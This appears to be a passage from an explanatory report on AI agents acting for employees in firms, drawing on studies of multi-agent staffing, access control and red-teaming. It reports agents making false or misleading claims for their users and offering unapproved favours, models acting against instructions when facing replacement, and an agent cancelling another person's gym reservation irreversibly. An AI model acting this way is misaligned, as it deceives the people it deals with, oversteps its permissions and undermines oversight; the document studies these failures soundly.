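Taraz and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Of the 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of these made false claims. For example, an agent might write that Alice was well prepared for the other job when she had privately told a colleague that she wasn't. Another 66 presented a true but secondary consideration as the real reason. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both jobs properly staffed.

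Stronger instructions about confidentiality protected the secret but not the truth.

| Instruction about confidentiality | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Agents that made no false or misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 20% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 21% |

Telling the agents never to lie on Alice's behalf didn't help either. In a test with five of the models, about 30 of 100 agents made false claims with or without that instruction. Two commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made false claims in only six of 40 cases, but Opus 5 often misled the others with true statements. Across all nine models, 31 of 180 agents also offered favours that no employee had approved, such as help with a review.

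These rates would probably be lower in a real firm. The researchers tested a single scenario and told the agents not to wait for approval or pass the decision to somebody else, to remove the easy ways out. A real agent could ask Alice what to say. But it is ordinary for employees to have private reasons for what they want, and for colleagues to ask for reasons. When an agent invents one, shared context gets worse even if the staffing works out, because the others come away with a false belief about Alice's skills and may give her more work she isn't prepared for.

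The agents also shouldn't simply have put the company first. An agent that aimed only to fill both jobs would have sent Alice or Carol to work with a man who had harassed her. A decent employer would rather leave the job empty and deal with Bob, but it can't if nobody tells it about the harassment.

### Whether an AI agent has interests of its own

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that this theory also fits AI agents that take on tasks for people or other AI agents.

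Rauba and colleagues argue, first, that an AI agent will always know things its principal doesn't, since it has its own instructions, tools and intermediate results. The principal could check everything, but for a person this may take longer than doing the task herself, and an AI supervisor can take in only so much text. Second, they argue that the agent's goals may diverge from the principal's. They cite experiments in which models deceived people or acted against instructions, for instance when the models faced replacement.

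Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything. They say that nobody can yet reliably interpret a model's internal calculations, and that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no effort. This seems right for the hospital firm, where a salesman who reads every message his agent sends saves at most the time he would have spent typing.

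The second part is more doubtful. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that people bring values to a job, while an AI system has no inherent values, only the objectives people program into it. These objectives still go wrong because nobody can specify them completely, and a gap in information can cause problems even when the objective is perfect. LaCroix therefore keeps the principal-agent framework without assuming that an AI agent wants anything for itself.

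The disagreement matters most for the choice of remedy. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the theory with a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works, so he pays the miner a $100 bonus for finding gold. It isn't obvious what would serve as the bonus for an AI agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that developers have more control over an agent than an employer has over a person, because they can program or train what it pursues, but that it is less clear how agents respond to incentives.

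However, an employee's agent can take on its user's interests, so its own may hardly matter. Alice's agent gained nothing by avoiding Bob, and the salesman's agent can act as though it had a commission at stake when only he does. The firm's best remedy might then be to change the salesman's commission, since that changes what he asks his agent to do. The firm could also remove the agent's permission to promise delivery dates, which would work regardless of the agent's or the salesman's interests.

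An employee's agent also has two principals, the employee and the firm. LaCroix points out that a system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another. The salesman wants the renewal and the founder wants the rotas to stay up, so whether the salesman's agent is "aligned" depends on whose goal it is judged against.

### Rules for an agent that serves many people

Organisations can avoid competing agents by having one agent serve everybody, but this creates confusion about who is in charge. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of a shared agent in workplace teams, one participant compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing".

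*Org-Agent* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed for this situation. The system has to work out who may decide, whose information is current, who may see it, and how to settle conflicting requests. A language model first breaks a request into small steps and records which steps depend on others. The system then carries out the steps in an order that fits those dependencies, applying the organisation's rules at each step.

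Suppose the salesman asks such an agent to promise shift-swapping by the 30th. Before answering, it would need to find out who can approve changes to the rota database. It would look up the testing rule and follow the links from that record to see whether someone has since changed five days to ten. It would also check whether the salesman may see other hospitals' outage reports. If the engineer had asked it to block the change, it would apply the firm's rule for conflicts before replying to either of them.

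Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with three language models on tasks involving 2 to 20 users. Each cell of the table shows the model's score out of 100 on its own, then with Org-Agent.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which instructions to accept | 63 → 74 | 78 → 88 | 62 → 65 |
| Following users' instructions | 59 → 73 | 81 → 84 | 63 → 82 |
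| Keeping information from people who may not see it | 97 → 98 | 71 → 75 | 64 → 47 |
| Giving information to people who may see it | 65 → 57 | 97 → 99 | 91 → 98 |
| Arranging a meeting everyone can attend | 37 → 60 | 76 → 79 | 36 → 52 |

The system improved most scores but didn't solve the problem of access. With Qwen3-32B, it helped more of the people entitled to the information but failed to keep it from more than half of those who weren't. An employee who knew this might hesitate to tell the agent anything private.

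Org-Agent also had trouble telling which information was current. On questions about facts and decisions that people later revised, it was right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for an ordinary keyword search. Both used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, so a newer model would probably do better. Still, an agent that mistakes the firm's old testing rule for the current one could be worse than an agent that finds nothing and asks.

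In the tests, the agent was told the overall objective, and the user with the most authority had priority when users conflicted. This is enough to settle a disagreement between a director and a team leader, but not one between a salesman and an engineer of equal rank who both claim to be serving the objective. Somebody at the firm would have to decide in advance which of them has the final say over a release, just as they would if no AI were involved.

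### Which human problems carry over

**Limited attention.** Before making a promise, the salesman's agent could ask every other agent in the firm for reasons not to make it. The support desk's agent might then mention the two wards. People can't do this, because nobody would read questions from 4,680 colleagues. AI agents would have limits too. If each sent every other agent five 50-token questions a day, each would receive about 1.2 million tokens of questions daily, more than four times what an agent in the 1,024-member team could take in at once.

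The employees' own attention may become the tighter limit. Suppose an engineer's agent receives 60 requests a day and refers one in ten to her. If each takes her five minutes, she spends half an hour a day on them. If agents make asking so easy that 600 requests arrive, she spends five hours. This is reasoning from the human case, but there is some direct evidence that serving more people is harder for an AI agent. In the meeting task, each additional user lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate by about 4.6 percentage points, or 1.7 with Org-Agent.

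**Loss in relays.** The founder can put her exact words into every employee's agent, so they no longer have to pass through directors, managers and team leaders. But messages between colleagues may take more steps. The salesman's meaning takes one step when he talks to the engineer directly, and three when he tells his agent, which tells her agent, which tells her. If each step preserved 90 per cent, as in the example of Williamson's model, 73 per cent would arrive instead of 90. Nobody has measured that fraction for employees' agents, and it may well be higher than for people, at least for numbers and names. But a better memory would not have helped the agents in *Trilemma*, because they left out the real reason deliberately.

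**Local goals.** The evidence is mixed, partly because it concerns different uses of AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. Participants came from research and development and from the commercial side, and spent a day working on solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each side, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4.

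Without AI, the company's researchers tended to propose technical solutions and its commercial staff commercial ones. Both groups produced more balanced proposals with AI, and individuals using it did about as well as pairs without it.

Because the assignment was random and the problems were real, this is strong evidence that an AI assistant can narrow the differences between what departments propose, but weaker evidence that the departments understood each other better. Everyone with AI used the same tool and had the same prompting training, which may have drawn their proposals towards the same middle ground. A chemist can also use AI to write a sensible section on pricing without learning how her commercial colleagues think. If one person with AI can replace a pair, the firm may even arrange fewer conversations between departments, leaving fewer chances for someone to mention something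 like the two wards.

The tool was also an assistant, and a person decided what to submit. An agent that acts for one side might behave quite differently. In *Trilemma*, the employees had asked their agents only to handle the staffing, yet nearly all the agents adopted their employee's private preference as the goal. Taraz and colleagues also looked at runs in which Alice and Carol had already told each other that they both avoided Bob. In 105 of these, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. The agent made some cooperative gesture in 74 of the 105 runs, but in 26 it only urged Carol's side to take the job with Bob.

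**Divergent interests.** An employee's agent could make it harder to hide bad news. If the director's agent can read a team leader's test results directly, the team leader can no longer describe a 65-day problem as "a short delay". But an agent can also search its user's whole history for the most convincing excuse. In *Trilemma*, 41 agents made false claims, but only eight invented them outright. Most of the rest started from something true, such as a real past project, and drew a conclusion that other messages contradicted. Such claims are hard for a colleague to catch. The *Trilemma* evidence concerns a private preference, so applying it to a salesman's commission is an extrapolation.

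**Newcomers without history.** A new engineer's agent could read years of the firm's records on its first morning. The founder could put the same testing rule in every agent and tell everyone she had done so. The other engineers would then know that the newcomer's agent has the rule, which is more than Weber's uninformed groups knew about the people joining them. But they wouldn't know what private instructions the newcomer has added, or which the agent follows when those instructions conflict with the rule. When an employee leaves, the firm must either delete her agent's memory, which may contain the only record of why the database works as it does, or keep it along with everything she said in confidence. These are arguments by analogy, apart from the finding that agents can struggle to tell old information from new.

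### What firms have found so far

There is little published evidence about employees' agents in ordinary work. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), which comes closest in its setting, describes a live internal platform with more than 100 AI agents, each acting for a particular person. The agents had their own instructions and memory, and a timer activated them every few minutes. They posted in forums, sent one another direct messages, arranged meetings and traded goods. By the time of the study, they had weeks of shared history.

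The researchers concluded that "the reliability of an individual agent does not predict network behavior". If the hospital firm tested its agents one at a time, it would miss a failure that appears only when a customer's request involves both the salesman's agent and the engineer's. The salesman's agent would pass because it answers customers promptly and keeps his accounts, and the engineer's would pass because it never lets through an untested change.

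The researchers were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and their conclusion is qualitative. Their study can show that a network of agents may fail in ways that tests of single agents miss, but the founder can't use it to estimate how often this would happen in a normal week.

The founder could correct her agents faster than she could correct people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. In the first kind, the organisation can act on the whole system. On the day she learned of the problem, the founder could stop all 4,681 agents from promising delivery dates, whereas retraining that many people would take months. But she controls only her own firm's agents. If the hospital's purchasing manager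 also has an agent, and the salesman's agent has already promised it the feature, changing the rules for her agents won't take back the promise.

Taraz and colleagues mention a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent did so by cancelling another member's reservation through an unsecured part of the booking system. The man had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it.
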